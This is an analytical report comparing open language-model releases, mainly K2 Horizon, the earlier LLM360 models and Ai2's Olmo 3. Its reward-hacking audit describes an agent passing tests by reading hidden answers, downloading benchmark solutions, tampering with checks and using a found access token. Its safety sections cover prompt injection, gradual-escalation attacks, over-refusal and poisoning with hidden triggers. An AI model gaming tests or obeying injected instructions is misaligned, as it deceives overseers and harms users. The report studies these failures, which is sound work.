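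The team claims that the flagship was the strongest or second-strongest open-weight model on most agentic and coding benchmarks at release. This is true against the four rivals in the table, where the flagship came first or second on eight of 12 such tests. With Qwen added, it came first or second on at most six, which is no more than half.

### Does openness cost performance?

MiniMax M3 is the closest match in size, with 428 billion total parameters and the same 23 billion active. K2 Horizon beats it on 10 of the 18 measures and loses on the other eight. So IFM published terabytes of training data and still built a model roughly as good as an open-weight rival of similar size. K2 Horizon also beats Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has more than twice as many active parameters, on all 17 measures that both have scores for.

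However, we can't use these results to work out how much performance a developer loses by publishing everything. The comparison doesn't control for release date or training compute. MiniMax M3 was already on Artificial Analysis's list in mid-June, at least 11 weeks before K2 Horizon came out, and the best open-weight score rose by 13 points that summer. A developer with more GPUs, newer methods or better teacher models could publish everything and still score higher than a competitor that publishes less.

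IFM also trained K2 Horizon using text that it doesn't redistribute and teacher models whose training data is secret, so the model doesn't show how well training on publishable data alone works. A proper experiment would require training the same model twice with the same compute, once on text the developer may publish and once on all the text it could get. Nobody has done this at the flagship's size.

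### Is it three times faster?

At launch, MBZUAI advertised a roughly threefold speed-up, which relies on a technique it calls "diffusion distillation". IFM later measured speed-ups of 1.2 to 2.2 times on K2 Horizon models.

A language model normally runs once for every token it writes. IFM's method, Uno, adds a LoRA adapter to a finished model. The adapter lets the model fill in a block of random placeholder tokens all at once. The original model then checks the block in a second run, which is quick because it processes all the proposed tokens in parallel.

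Suppose the draft gives token *x* a probability of *q*(*x*) and the original model gives it *p*(*x*). The program accepts the token with probability min(1, *p*/*q*). At the first rejection, it throws away the rest of the block and draws a replacement in proportion to max(*p* − *q*, 0), which favours tokens that the draft had underrated. The total chance of writing *x* is then

$$\min\big(p(x),q(x)\big)+\max\big(p(x)-q(x),0\big)=p(x)$$

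The first term covers accepted drafts and the second covers replacements. The output therefore follows the original model's probabilities exactly, which supports MBZUAI's statement that the method doesn't reduce quality. Training the 7B adapter took only about 60 hours on 64 H200s, or around half a percent of the GPU time estimated earlier for the 7B model itself.

The K2 Team measured the speed of two models on a single H200, first with one request at a time and then with 64 at once. Each request had about 1,000 random tokens of input and 8,000 of output.

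| Model | Tokens per run, one request | Speed-up, one request | Tokens per run, 64 requests | Speed-up, 64 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 2.7 | 2.2× | 1.9 | 1.5× |
| 0.9B | 1.7 | 1.2× | 1.5 | 1.2× |

The gain for the 7B is smaller with many requests because the GPU has less idle capacity for checking drafts. A company serving many customers would probably see a gain closer to 1.5 than 2.2.

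MBZUAI doesn't explain its figure of three, which may come from the paper on the method. *Unlocking Lossless Speedups in LLMs via Discrete Diffusion* (Sahoo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports speed-ups of "up to 3×" in its abstract. But the model they trained from scratch, which has the same dimensions as K2-Horizon-7B, ran only 2.2 times faster with one request and 1.5 times faster with 64.

Alternatively, someone may have confused speed with tokens per run. The adapter's model card, Institute of Foundation Models' *K2-Horizon-7B-Uno* (2026), lists an average of 2.71 tokens per run, which rounds to three. But a run that checks several candidate tokens takes longer than an ordinary one. With a single request, the 0.9B model produced 73% more tokens per run but only 18% more tokens per second.

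Neither figure applies to the flagship, because the November inventory lists Uno adapters only for the 7B and 0.9B models. Artificial Analysis tested the flagship through a commercial service and measured 119 tokens per second, compared with a median of 75 for similar models. The first token took 17 seconds to arrive, compared with a median of about two. Both results depend on the provider's hardware as well as the model.

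### The reward-hacking audit

An agent can pass a test without doing the work, for example by finding the answer in a file that the test's designers forgot to hide. Researchers call this reward hacking. The K2 Team looked for it in the attempts behind the flagship's Terminal-Bench score, using a method from Artificial Analysis. The model had tried each of the 89 tasks eight times and passed 500 of the 712 attempts. The team used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge whether the agent had really solved the problem in each pass, based on the full record of the attempt, the task, the reference solution and the test output.

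It flagged 24 passes, or 4.8%, on 10 different tasks. Counting them as failures lowers the score from 70.2% to 66.9%.

| Method | Passes flagged |
|---|---|
| Reading the expected answer in setup files | 8 |
| Copying the fix from the original open-source project | 5 |
| Using a correct answer left in the task's files, such as its version history | 5 |
| Downloading the benchmark's own solution | 4 |
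| Tampering with the test or exploiting a flaw in it | 2 |

In one attempt, the agent had to recover a damaged database, but opening the database deleted the file it needed. The agent found a GitHub access token on the machine and guessed that the task came from a public benchmark. It located the benchmark, wrote "Jackpot!", then downloaded the missing file and completed the recovery. The word "Jackpot" appears in four of the 500 passing records, and the judge flagged all four.

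The adjusted score isn't comparable with the rivals' unadjusted scores, which cheating may also have inflated. The audit also covers only one benchmark and relies on one model's judgement. The team had reduced opportunities for cheating on SWE-bench Pro and SWE-Atlas-QnA by cutting off internet access, which would have prevented the copied fixes and downloaded solutions.

The token in the database example resembles the GitHub token that accidentally gave agents access to the solutions to their training tasks during reinforcement learning. The model may have learned from that accident to look for tokens. The audit doesn't test this idea, but outsiders could by leaving a harmless token in a practice environment and comparing checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning.

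### Safety in chat

The K2 Team tested safety in ordinary conversation with 16,458 prompts per model, in 88 sets drawn from 65 published datasets. GPT-5.6 Terra judged the final answers. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The team warns that the scores are probably optimistic because it tried each prompt once and didn't let an attacker adapt to the model's replies.

The flagship averaged 0.901, the same as K2-V2, but the two models fail in different ways. K2-V2 is better at resisting jailbreaks (0.967 to 0.918), prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, and at handling cybersecurity and privacy (0.911 to 0.828). K2 Horizon is much less likely to refuse harmless requests, scoring 0.800 to K2-V2's 0.637, but it still refuses about half of the harmless prompts in the two hardest sets, which contain requests that only sound dangerous.

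The flagship handles plainly harmful requests well, scoring 0.976. The smallest model scores 0.873 on the same requests, so this ability declines only gradually as the models get smaller. The flagship does worse when someone tries to override or extract its instructions (0.705 and 0.735 in two tests) or asks for help with cyberattacks (0.760). These weaknesses are about the same at every size, so the team attributes them to the training recipe.

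The team also tested responses on topics that are sensitive in the United Arab Emirates. The flagship refused 99.5% of harmful requests about UAE targets, including government bodies, members of the royal family and critical infrastructure. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each refused 96%. When asked leading questions about UAE institutions and people, the flagship declined 12% and gave a fully neutral answer to 71%. The team considers balanced engagement ideal, but readers abroad may want to see which answers about the UAE government it counts as balanced, because the model was made in that country. One of the two related knowledge tests uses a proprietary database, so outsiders can't easily repeat it.

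### Safety as an agent

The same model is much less safe when it has tools. The K2 Team used the same agent software to test four models on 311 tasks in isolated environments, 254 of them malicious and 57 harmless. In direct tasks, the user openly asked for something harmful. In injection tasks, the user's request was innocent, but a web page, file or tool output contained hostile instructions. In escalation tasks, a series of reasonable-looking requests led gradually towards harm.

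GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, read the records of the direct and injection tasks and rated any harmful help from 0 (none) to 3 (substantial or complete). People graded the escalation tasks. For direct and injection tasks, the table gives the share of malicious tasks in which the tested model provided no usable help (a rating of 0 or 1). For escalation tasks, it gives the share in which the tested model refused every harmful step.

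| Setting | Tasks | K2 Horizon | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 194 | 66.0% | 77.3% | 74.7% | 65.5% |
| Injected instructions | 40 | 37.5% | 55.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Gradual escalation | 20 | 25.0% | 50.0% | 25.0% | 30.0% |
| All malicious tasks | 254 | 58.3% | 71.6% | 65.4% | 58.7% |
| Harmless tasks completed | 57 | 86.0% | 77.2% | 89.5% | 86.0% |

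K2 Horizon is about as safe as DeepSeek-V4-Flash and clearly less safe than GLM-5.2. Its result on injected instructions differs from Kimi K3's by one task out of 40, and each model tried each task only once. The absolute results are more concerning than these comparisons, because the flagship fully refused only one of the 40 injection tasks and gave substantial or complete help with 22.

Whether K2 Horizon refuses a harmful request depends heavily on how the request is worded. It fully refused 84.3% of direct requests in the general-misuse group, where the harmful purpose is usually stated in plain language. It refused only 30.0% of the malicious tasks involving files, while GLM-5.2 refused 85.0%. The team calls this shallow safety because the model responds more to alarming words than to the consequences of an action.

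A larger model doesn't solve the problem. The 32B gave no usable help in 59.1% of malicious tasks, slightly better than the flagship, but it also completed only 66.7% of the harmless ones, so it probably failed some of the malicious tasks because it couldn't do them, not because it refused. Although MBZUAI promotes the family for agentic work, the team concludes that none of the six models is ready for unattended work with broad permissions, and recommends human approval for consequential actions.

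The team didn't test whether the models could help someone develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or how well they deceive and persuade. MBZUAI's launch announcement didn't mention safety, and the results above appeared in the November report, two months after the weights came out.

### What publishing data and code changes

The chat tests assumed an ordinary user without special access. But people who download the weights can fine-tune the model until it stops refusing harmful requests, and IFM can't recall their copies. A fully open release also raises the question of how much risk the data and code add once the weights are public.

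Publishing the training data probably adds little for someone who just wants a model that will comply with harmful requests, because fine-tuning is far easier and cheaper than retraining the flagship from that data. The training code and data pipelines are more concerning because they can improve other models as well. A group with a capable model and few scruples could use IFM's reinforcement-learning software and task generators to make it a better agent. Few open releases include such pipelines, so this help is hard to find elsewhere.

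Leaving dangerous text out of the training data is one of the few safeguards that may still work after a model is downloaded. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning meant to teach them the missing knowledge, and they showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They could still use such information when it appeared in their input, for example through a search tool.

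This finding supports both publishing training data and withholding some of it. A developer that publishes a filtered dataset lets outsiders check that the filter worked, without releasing dangerous text. But if it also publishes the unfiltered version, or a precise list of what it removed, it shows an attacker what to put back. A developer could therefore reasonably keep the removed documents private while publishing the rest.

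Another risk is that attackers who know a developer's sources can plant text in them for the next model to learn. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 documents were enough to install a hidden trigger in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. But keeping the sources secret offers limited protection, because attackers already know that developers train on the public web. Publishing the data also lets outsiders look for planted documents, whereas detecting the poisoning from the weights alone is very hard without knowing the trigger.

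The usual defence of openness is that more people can look for problems. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter, summarises an open letter that makes this argument against restrictions on open models. The letter also warns that closed models create concentrated points of failure. The letter is about open-weight models, though, and people can test how a model behaves without seeing any training data. The data is useful afterwards, for finding out why a model misbehaves.

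Auditors can search K2 Horizon's released pre-training text for dangerous material, which would begin to fill the gap in the team's weapons testing. They could also remove what they found and retrain the 0.9B model, the cheapest of the six to train, to see what knowledge is lost. This would be an imperfect version of the *Deep Ignorance* experiment because part of the original text is missing.

Auditors are less well equipped to investigate the agent failures, the most serious in the team's results. To find out whether the training examples ever showed an agent ignoring hostile instructions in a web page or file, they would mostly need the mid- and post-training data, which is unpublished. They can read the pipeline code to see whether IFM designed it to produce such examples, but they can't count how many the model saw.

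IFM published the weights first and much of the data later, so auditors could not examine that data until the model could no longer be withdrawn. Publishing the data a few weeks before the weights would let auditors examine it first, with little inconvenience to anyone who wants to use the model.

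## The earlier LLM360 models, from Amber to K2 Think V2

The LLM360 project released its first two models in December 2023. Each had 6.7 billion parameters, and the team published all the pre-training text for both, which IFM has not done for K2 Horizon. Later models were up to ten times larger. IFM departed from the project's usual practice with one of them, K2 Think, by building it on an Alibaba model whose training data is secret.

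### Amber and CrystalCoder

As language models improved in 2023, developers disclosed less about them. Many releases contained only the final weights and the code to run them. Liu and colleagues argued that researchers who wanted to know how a model acquires an ability therefore had to either study only the finished model or pay to train their own. Pythia, a family of models from the non-profit group EleutherAI, already came with 154 checkpoints, but EleutherAI had trained it on only 0.3 trillion tokens, while new models were using one or two trillion.

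For Amber, the LLM360 team copied the architecture of Meta's 7B LLaMA model and followed its training settings as closely as possible. The team combined public datasets totaling 1.26 trillion tokens. About half came from RefinedWeb, a filtered web collection, and nearly a quarter was source code. The team shuffled the text, split it into 360 equal chunks and saved a checkpoint after each one, so outsiders can look up which data Amber had been trained on by each checkpoint.

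LLM360 trained CrystalCoder on about 1.4 trillion tokens in three stages. The first used general text, the second mixed in source code, and the third used mostly Python and web languages. The team published 143 checkpoints, the processed data, and the scripts for mixing it.

Amber did worse than the model it imitated, averaging 45.2 on four standard tests compared with LLaMA's 49.7. Liu and colleagues pointed to the training data, since Meta hadn't described its dataset in enough detail to copy and they had combined public datasets without cleaning them further. CrystalCoder, which used a more carefully designed mix, averaged 50.9.

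Bad data may not be the whole explanation, because Amber's training also had other problems. The team never saved the optimizer state, so every restart reset it. Four of the 360 data chunks made the loss impossible to compute, so the team skipped them and reused the first four chunks. It also saved the early checkpoints at lower precision than intended.

Liu and colleagues described these faults frankly, but their paper contradicts itself about the optimizer state. The comparison table and the conclusion both list it as released with Amber, LLM360's first release, although according to the section on training problems it was never saved.

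### What researchers did with Amber

The team used Amber to study how much training text a model memorises. It took 1,000 passages from each chunk, gave the model the first 32 tokens of each, and compared the next 32 tokens it wrote (*G*) with the real ones (*S*):

$$\mathrm{score} = \frac{1}{32}\sum_{i=1}^{32}\mathbf{1}\left[S_{32+i}=G_{32+i}\right]$$

A score of 1 means the model reproduced the continuation exactly, which happened with more than 1% of the passages. Each checkpoint had memorized its most recent training text much better than older text. Memorization of a given chunk declined slightly as training continued, then improved again, even though the model was no longer training on that chunk. This experiment requires the checkpoints, the training text and the order in which the model was trained on it.

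Other studies need only the checkpoints. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, used Amber to find out when a model begins to represent things like whether a statement is true or toxic. They trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity at different points in pre-training. The classifiers were accurate early in pre-training, long before the model was fine-tuned to behave well. They also extracted directions in this activity from pre-training checkpoints and used them to steer the fine-tuned chat model toward more trustworthy behavior. The steering experiment is stronger evidence than the classifiers' accuracy alone because it changed what the model did, whereas a classifier can pick up information that the model never uses.

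### K2-65B and the cost of publishing everything

K2-65B, also called K2 Diamond, came out in 2024 and was nearly ten times the size of Amber. The team trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens using 480 GPUs. *LLM360 K2* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) says that almost all earlier fully reproducible models had 12 billion parameters or fewer, so the training of larger ones remained largely a trade secret.

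Liu, Tan and colleagues compared K2-65B with Meta's Llama 2 70B and reported similar results on standard tests, with better scores in mathematics, coding and medicine, for about 35% less compute. The compute figure matches the usual estimate based on parameter and token counts, since Llama 2 70B was trained on 2 trillion tokens. But Llama 2 was already old. They acknowledged that Llama 3 performed better, and used this to argue that releasing K2-65B added no new risk.

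The team released the training data in the exact order used, divided into chunks that match the checkpoints. Each chunk had nearly the same mix of sources as the whole stage of training, so a change in the mix is unlikely to explain a sudden change between two checkpoints. The team also published the raw answers behind the test scores and a browsable gallery of how different checkpoints responded to the same prompts.

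It could do all this partly because it had assembled K2-65B's data from collections that others had already made public. RefinedWeb supplied 47% of the tokens, according to LLM360's model card for K2-65B, and Wikipedia supplied 10% after the team repeated it six times. Books made up another 6%. One training sample printed in the paper is the copyright page of a 2002 book by Charles Rosen, which includes the words "All rights reserved". Publishing the complete data therefore meant republishing books that were still under copyright. The team released the dataset under an open licence but noted that the licence doesn't cover the rights in the underlying text.

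Storage also limited the release. The team saved 380 checkpoints but uploaded only 140, because each took up more than 100 GB. By coincidence, K2 Horizon's six models also have 380 checkpoints in total, all of them public.

Even K2-65B relied on a model whose training data is secret. To make the chat version, the team fine-tuned K2-65B on a million conversations from OpenHermes-2.5, most of them derived from text written by OpenAI's GPT-4. Outsiders can read those conversations but can't trace them back any further. GPT-OSS later created the same problem for K2 Horizon on a much larger scale.

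### K2 Think and its disputed scores

IFM and the Abu Dhabi technology company G42 released K2 Think in September 2025. Cheng, Fan and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and did only the post-training themselves (*K2-Think*, 2025). They chose Qwen because it hadn't been tuned for reasoning, which made the effect of their own training easier to see.

The team fine-tuned Qwen on a public set of worked answers, then used reinforcement learning on nearly 92,000 problems with answers a program could check. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, reinforcement learning improved the fine-tuned model by only about 5%. The same training applied directly to Qwen improved it by nearly 40%, though the result was still worse than the fine-tuned model. The team suspected that heavy fine-tuning leaves a model less able to explore new approaches. IFM later trained K2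 Horizon's flagship with reinforcement learning before fine-tuning.

The finished K2 Think was a system of several models. One model read the question and wrote a plan, but no answer. The 32B model then answered three times, and another model compared the answers in pairs and kept the best. In describing the method, Cheng and colleagues identify the other models only as "an instruction-tuned Language Model" and "an independent LLM".

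MBZUAI (2025) called K2 Think "a leading open-source system" and said it outperformed flagship reasoning models 20 times its size. But The National's *UAE’s MBZUAI launches K2 Think, a smaller AI system to rival OpenAI* (2025) noted that the university didn't claim to match the strongest systems in every area.

Researchers at ETH Zurich's SRI Lab, which runs the MathArena benchmark, objected to the results that same month in a post called *Debunking the Claims of K2-Think*. Their most serious charge was that K2 Think's training data contained about half of the 173 questions in Omni-MATH-HARD, one of the four mathematics tests, and about a fifth of the programming problems used to evaluate the model. They also objected that Cheng and colleagues had given K2 Think outside help and three tries at each question while its rivals had one, and had run OpenAI's GPT-OSS models at medium effort instead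 of high.

Cheng and colleagues also report how the 32B model did on its own, and those figures support the complaint about outside help. Their headline score pools all 263 mathematics questions, so Omni-MATH-HARD accounts for two thirds of it. The table shows recalculated results for the 32B model alone and adds an average that weights the four tests equally.

| Model | All questions pooled | Plain average of four tests |
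|---|---|---|
| K2 Think, full system | 68.0 | 76.6 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 67.2 | 78.5 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B (NVIDIA) | 65.8 | 74.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 64.4 | 77.8 |
| K2 Think, 32B model alone | 63.6 | 71.8 |

Without the helpers, K2 Think falls from first to last in this group. Even with them, it trails GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek V3.1 when each test counts equally. It's reasonable to present a system instead of a bare model, but Cheng and colleagues credited the result to "just a 32B parameter model". Their rivals could also have used a planner and three tries.

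The paper also misstates a programming result. Cheng and colleagues write that K2 Think significantly outperformed GPT-OSS 20B on LiveCodeBench, by 63.97 to 42.20, but their table lists 73.22 for GPT-OSS 20B and 42.20 for a different model.

The ETH researchers could find the overlap with the test questions because K2 Think's post-training data was public. They could not run the same check on the text Alibaba used to pre-train Qwen. The dispute is therefore a good argument for publishing training data, even though it was uncomfortable for IFM.

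IFM's announcements of the next version don't mention the dispute, but they address contamination. MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (2026) lists "decontamination against key evaluation benchmarks" among the improvements to the reinforcement-learning dataset, which suggests that the team hadn't properly removed benchmark questions from the earlier version.

### K2-V2 and the "fully sovereign" K2 Think

To make K2 Think without Qwen, IFM needed a strong base model of its own. In December 2025 it released K2-V2, a dense model with 70 billion parameters trained on about 12 trillion tokens, more than eight times as many as K2-65B. The team reported that K2-V2 outperformed Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and approached the performance of the much larger Qwen3-235B. After mid-training, the team used only supervised fine-tuning and left reinforcement learning for later.

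The team was cautious about synthetic data. *K2-V2* advises developers to base generated text on real documents and says the team prioritized natural text in pre-training. The team still included about 950 billion words of generated questions and answers, all based on documents in its TxT360 corpus, alongside 3.5 trillion words of English web text.

The team removed duplicates from the whole web collection, then deliberately repeated the documents it considered best, judging quality partly by how many years a page had stayed online. Removing duplicates first let the team control how often the model read each document, which would otherwise have depended on how often people had copied the page.

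K2-V2 came with two new datasets, TxT360-Midas for mid-training and TxT360-3efforts for fine-tuning. The second contains answers written with different amounts of reasoning. Together with the pre-training data, the two datasets covered every stage of training.

IFM released K2 Think V2 in January 2026, building it on the fine-tuned version of K2-V2. It used only about 250 steps of reinforcement learning, allowing answers of up to 32,000 tokens for the first 200 steps and up to 64,000 for the rest. MBZUAI cites tests by Artificial Analysis in which the model scored four points higher than K2-V2 on the overall index. Its hallucination rate fell from 89% to 52%, so it still gave a wrong answer slightly more than half the time when it should have admitted that it didn't know.

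MBZUAI (2026) presented K2 Think V2 as "the first to be open from end-to-end" and described earlier versions as "open and widely accessible". This implies that the first K2 Think was not fully open, though the university did not say so directly. MBZUAI also called every stage of the new model "independently reproducible".

IFM used "fully sovereign" to mean that it controlled the whole process and no longer depended on another developer's base model. This is separate from openness, because a company could be sovereign in this sense and publish nothing. IFM still used other people's material. The team added science questions from one of NVIDIA's Nemotron datasets, and a French company's model had written K2-V2's synthetic questions and answers. In the same post that describes the NVIDIA questions, IFM said it had used "only IFM-curated data". That is accurate if "curated" means that IFM selected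 the data, but it doesn't mean that IFM or anyone else in the UAE created it.

### The releases on the checklist

The table scores the main releases on the same checklist as K2 Horizon.

| Component | Amber | K2-65B | K2 Think | K2-V2 | K2 Think V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| Licence | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| Pre-training data | Full | Full | None | Full | Full |
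| Mid- and post-training data | Partial | Full | Partial | Full | Full |
| Code | Full | Full | Partial | Full | Full |
| Checkpoints | Full | Full | None | Full | Partial |
| Logs | Full | Full | Partial | Full | Partial |
| Evaluations | Full | Full | Partial | Full | Full |

Amber loses a point because its chat versions used public datasets that the team named but didn't host. K2 Think V2 inherits most of its scores from K2-V2. It has two partial scores because IFM's post links to data and code for the reinforcement-learning stage but not to checkpoints or logs.

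The scores for K2-V2 and K2 Think V2 rely heavily on IFM's own descriptions, and outside assessments differ. According to MBZUAI, Artificial Analysis ranked both models joint first for openness with Ai2's Olmo 3. The European Open Source AI Index links to data for both the base and final models, but its note on data documentation reads only "Some information on data found", and it calls K2 Think V2 a "Large open-weights model".

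### What K2 Horizon changed

With K2 Horizon, IFM went from one base model at a time to six and applied reinforcement learning to four of them. The K2 Team describes this as extending K2-V2's approach to the complete development of a model family.

The move to a mixture of experts saved much computation. By the usual rule of thumb, pre-training K2-V2 took about 5.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, more than any of the six K2 Horizon models and about twice as many as the 375B flagship. The flagship has over five times as many parameters as K2-V2 but uses only a third as many per token. It also scored far higher than its predecessor at launch, though some of that improvement must come from IFM's newer teacher models and additional post-training.

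IFM also abandoned its caution about synthetic data. K2-V2's synthetic questions and answers started from existing documents, while programs generated most of the mathematics problems that K2 Horizon's teacher models solved. Test scores can't show which approach works better, because the two generations differ in too many other ways.

K2 Horizon's release is larger than K2-V2's in almost every respect, but its data is less complete. IFM says it published all of K2-V2's training text, including the mid-training and fine-tuning sets, while anyone who wants the equivalent data for K2 Horizon has to regenerate it. K2-V2 is still the better choice for a study that needs to search everything a large model was trained on.

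## Ai2's OLMo models

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, has released fully open language models since 2024. Its largest has 32 billion parameters, less than a tenth as many as K2 Horizon's flagship. But Ai2 publishes the text used at every stage of training, including the later stages for which IFM published only pipelines.

### From OLMo to Olmo 3

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started Ai2 in 2014. Ai2 released its first OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, in February 2024 for researchers who wanted to study how a model learns. *Dolma* (2024) describes their training text, a public corpus of three trillion tokens. It also describes OLMo-1B, a small model that Ai2 trained to check that the corpus worked. OLMo-1B did better on average than TinyLlama, a model of similar size trained on about as many tokens, though it scored higher on only four of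 the eight tests.

Ai2 followed with OLMo 2, releasing models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters in November 2024 and one with 32 billion in March 2025. Ai2 added a mid-training stage with its own dataset, Dolmino. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the release included the full training data, the logs and thousands of intermediate checkpoints.

Ai2 released Olmo 3, no longer spelled "OLMo", on 20 November 2025 in two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Ai2's launch post, *Olmo 3*, calls the published material the "model flow", meaning every stage, checkpoint, dataset and piece of software needed to make the model. Olmo 3 Think writes out its reasoning before answering, and Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly. Three weeks later Ai2 released Olmo 3.1, whose Think model had another 21 days of reinforcement learning on 224 GPUs. A year on, Olmo 3.1 is still the latest large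 model in the series.

Ai2's 2026 releases were smaller. Olmo Hybrid replaces some of the attention layers with recurrent ones, which keep a compact running summary of the text. Ai2 reported in October that it matched Olmo 3 7B on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, after training on 49% fewer tokens. The newest release, which Ai2 described in *Introducing Olmicro* on 30 November, consists of five base models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters.

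### What went into Olmo 3

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) traces the pre-training text from the raw web to the final mix. Ai2 began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl. Filtering out spam, adult sites, very short pages and non-English pages left 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. The final mix contains 3.15 billion, about one in 80 of the originals.

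| Source | Tokens available | Tokens used | Share of the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages from Common Crawl | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% |
| Scientific and academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% |
| Source code from GitHub | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.9% |
| Mathematical web pages | 34 billion | 152 billion | 2.6% |
| arXiv papers | 21 billion | 51 billion | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.7 billion | 2.5 billion | 0.04% |

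Training therefore made about three passes over the code and between four and five over the mathematical pages. Ai2 collected the PDFs with its own crawler, which identified itself to websites, followed their rules for crawlers and did not bypass paywalls.

To choose the proportions, the team trained a swarm of models with only 30 million parameters, each on 3 billion tokens and a different random mix, using about five models for every category of data. It scored each one by how well it predicted the correct answers to benchmark questions:

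$$\mathrm{BPB} = \frac{-\log_2 p(\text{answer}\mid\text{question})}{\text{length of the answer in bytes}}$$

BPB stands for bits per byte, and lower is better. Tiny models get most hard questions wrong whatever they were trained on, so the number of right answers would not distinguish a good mix from a bad one, but the probability they give to the right answer still does. The team then fitted a formula linking the mix to the score on each task and searched for the mix with the best predicted average, without repeating any category more than about four to seven times.

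IFM also used small models to choose K2 Horizon's mix, but its largest had 1.5 billion parameters, and IFM predicted how the ranking of mixes would change with scale. Ai2 doesn't make that prediction, so it assumes that a mix suited to a 30-million-parameter model also suits one a thousand times larger. If IFM's forecast is correct, there is reason to doubt that assumption.

Ai2 trained the 7B model on the whole mix of 5.93 trillion tokens but stopped the 32B at 5.5 trillion. It then put the 32B through two parallel mid-training runs of 100 billion tokens each, merged the results, and trained the merged model on a final 100 billion tokens with long documents. By the usual rule of thumb, training the 32B took about 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, less than half as many as K2 Horizon's flagship required.

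### Publishing the data from the later stages

After finishing the base model, Ai2 trained Olmo 3 Think in three steps and published a dataset for each under the name Dolci. The first dataset contains worked answers for supervised fine-tuning. The second contains pairs of answers to the same question, one better than the other, for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. The third contains problems for reinforcement learning. Ai2 published separate sets for the 7B and 32B Think models and for the Instruct models.

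Because Ai2 publishes Olmo 3's training data, anyone can search it to check whether the model was trained on a particular problem. For K2 Horizon, they can only use IFM's pipelines to generate similar problems. Ai2 also publishes its processing code, so developers can change the recipe as well as inspect the data.

K2 Horizon's mid- and post-training data may be harder to release than Olmo 3's. It includes tasks from outside vendors, text returned by a commercial search service and millions of records of agents working on other people's software. Olmo 3's data is less ambitious, consisting mostly of mathematics, code, instructions and chat, with some practice at calling functions. Storage doesn't explain the difference between the releases. K2 Horizon's 1.17 trillion tokens would take up about 1.5 TB at the same number of bytes per token as IFM's other collections, or 7% of what IFM already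 hosts.

Some questions require data from several training stages. Ettinger and colleagues cite experiments in which reinforcement learning with meaningless rewards improved a model about as much as correct rewards did. One explanation is that the model had already seen the test questions in mid-training, so any further training helped it recall the answers. Nobody outside Alibaba can check this for Qwen. Ai2 made Olmo 3 RL-Zero to address this problem. It trained the base model directly with reinforcement learning, using problems it had checked for overlap with the pre-training and mid-training text.

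### Which teachers Olmo 3 had

Olmo 3 was also trained on text from models whose training data is secret. DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B generated much of the reasoning in the fine-tuning data for Think. For the preference pairs, Ai2 took the better answers from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and the worse ones from Qwen3-0.6B, a model about a fiftieth of the size. This approach, called delta learning, relies on the gap in quality between the two answers, so neither has to be excellent. As with K2 Horizon, an outsider can trace an odd habit to the text another model generated, but not to that model's training data.

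Olmo 3 used much less model-generated text than K2 Horizon, though. Other models generated nearly half of the tokens in K2 Horizon's shared corpus. Ai2 kept generated questions, answers and chats out of pre-training, partly because such data has an outsized effect on test scores and would have made it hard to judge the other sources. Even if a model had written all of the mid-training and long-document data, that would be only about 5% of the tokens in Olmo 3's base training. Some of the ordinary web pages are presumably machine-written too, but no developer can count those reliably.

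Closed models had a less obvious influence on which web pages Ai2 kept. Ai2 scored pages for quality with a program whose training examples of good text came partly from OpenHermes-2.5, UltraChat and WildChat, which consist largely of answers by OpenAI's models. Pages that resemble a chatbot's answers may therefore have been more likely to be kept. Ai2 released both the 9 trillion tokens it chose from and the 6 trillion it used, so someone could measure this effect by comparing the two.

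### Results and score on the checklist

On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the 32B Instruct version of OLMo 2 scored 4.6 and Olmo 3.1 Think scored 80.6, mostly because the newer model was trained in step-by-step reasoning. Ettinger and colleagues also compared Olmo 3.1 Think with K2-V2, IFM's previous 70-billion-parameter model. Olmo scored higher on 11 of the 15 shared tests. Three of the four tests on which it scored lower were knowledge tests, where a larger model has an advantage because it can store more facts. Olmo also scored higher on seven of 16 tests against Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, an open-weight model of the same size trained on about six times as many tokens.

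Ettinger and colleagues claim more about the base models than their numbers support. They write that Olmo 3 outperforms K2-V2, but in their own table the unweighted average over five groups of tests is 69.3 for K2-V2 and 68.3 for Olmo 3 32B. The table uses a K2-V2 checkpoint uploaded in January 2026. K2-V2 is 11 points ahead in mathematics, while Olmo leads in code, general knowledge and question answering. A one-point gap is still a good result for Olmo, since K2-V2 has more than twice the parameters and used over four times the compute.

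Olmo 3 is well behind K2 Horizon, which came out ten months later. Olmo 3.1 Think scored 57.5 on the science test GPQA, while K2 Horizon's 7B model scored 75.6 on the test's Diamond subset. The question sets and settings differ, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

| Component | What Ai2 released for Olmo 3 32B | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Base, Think and Instruct models | Full |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 for weights and code; ODC-BY, an attribution licence, for the main data collections | Full |
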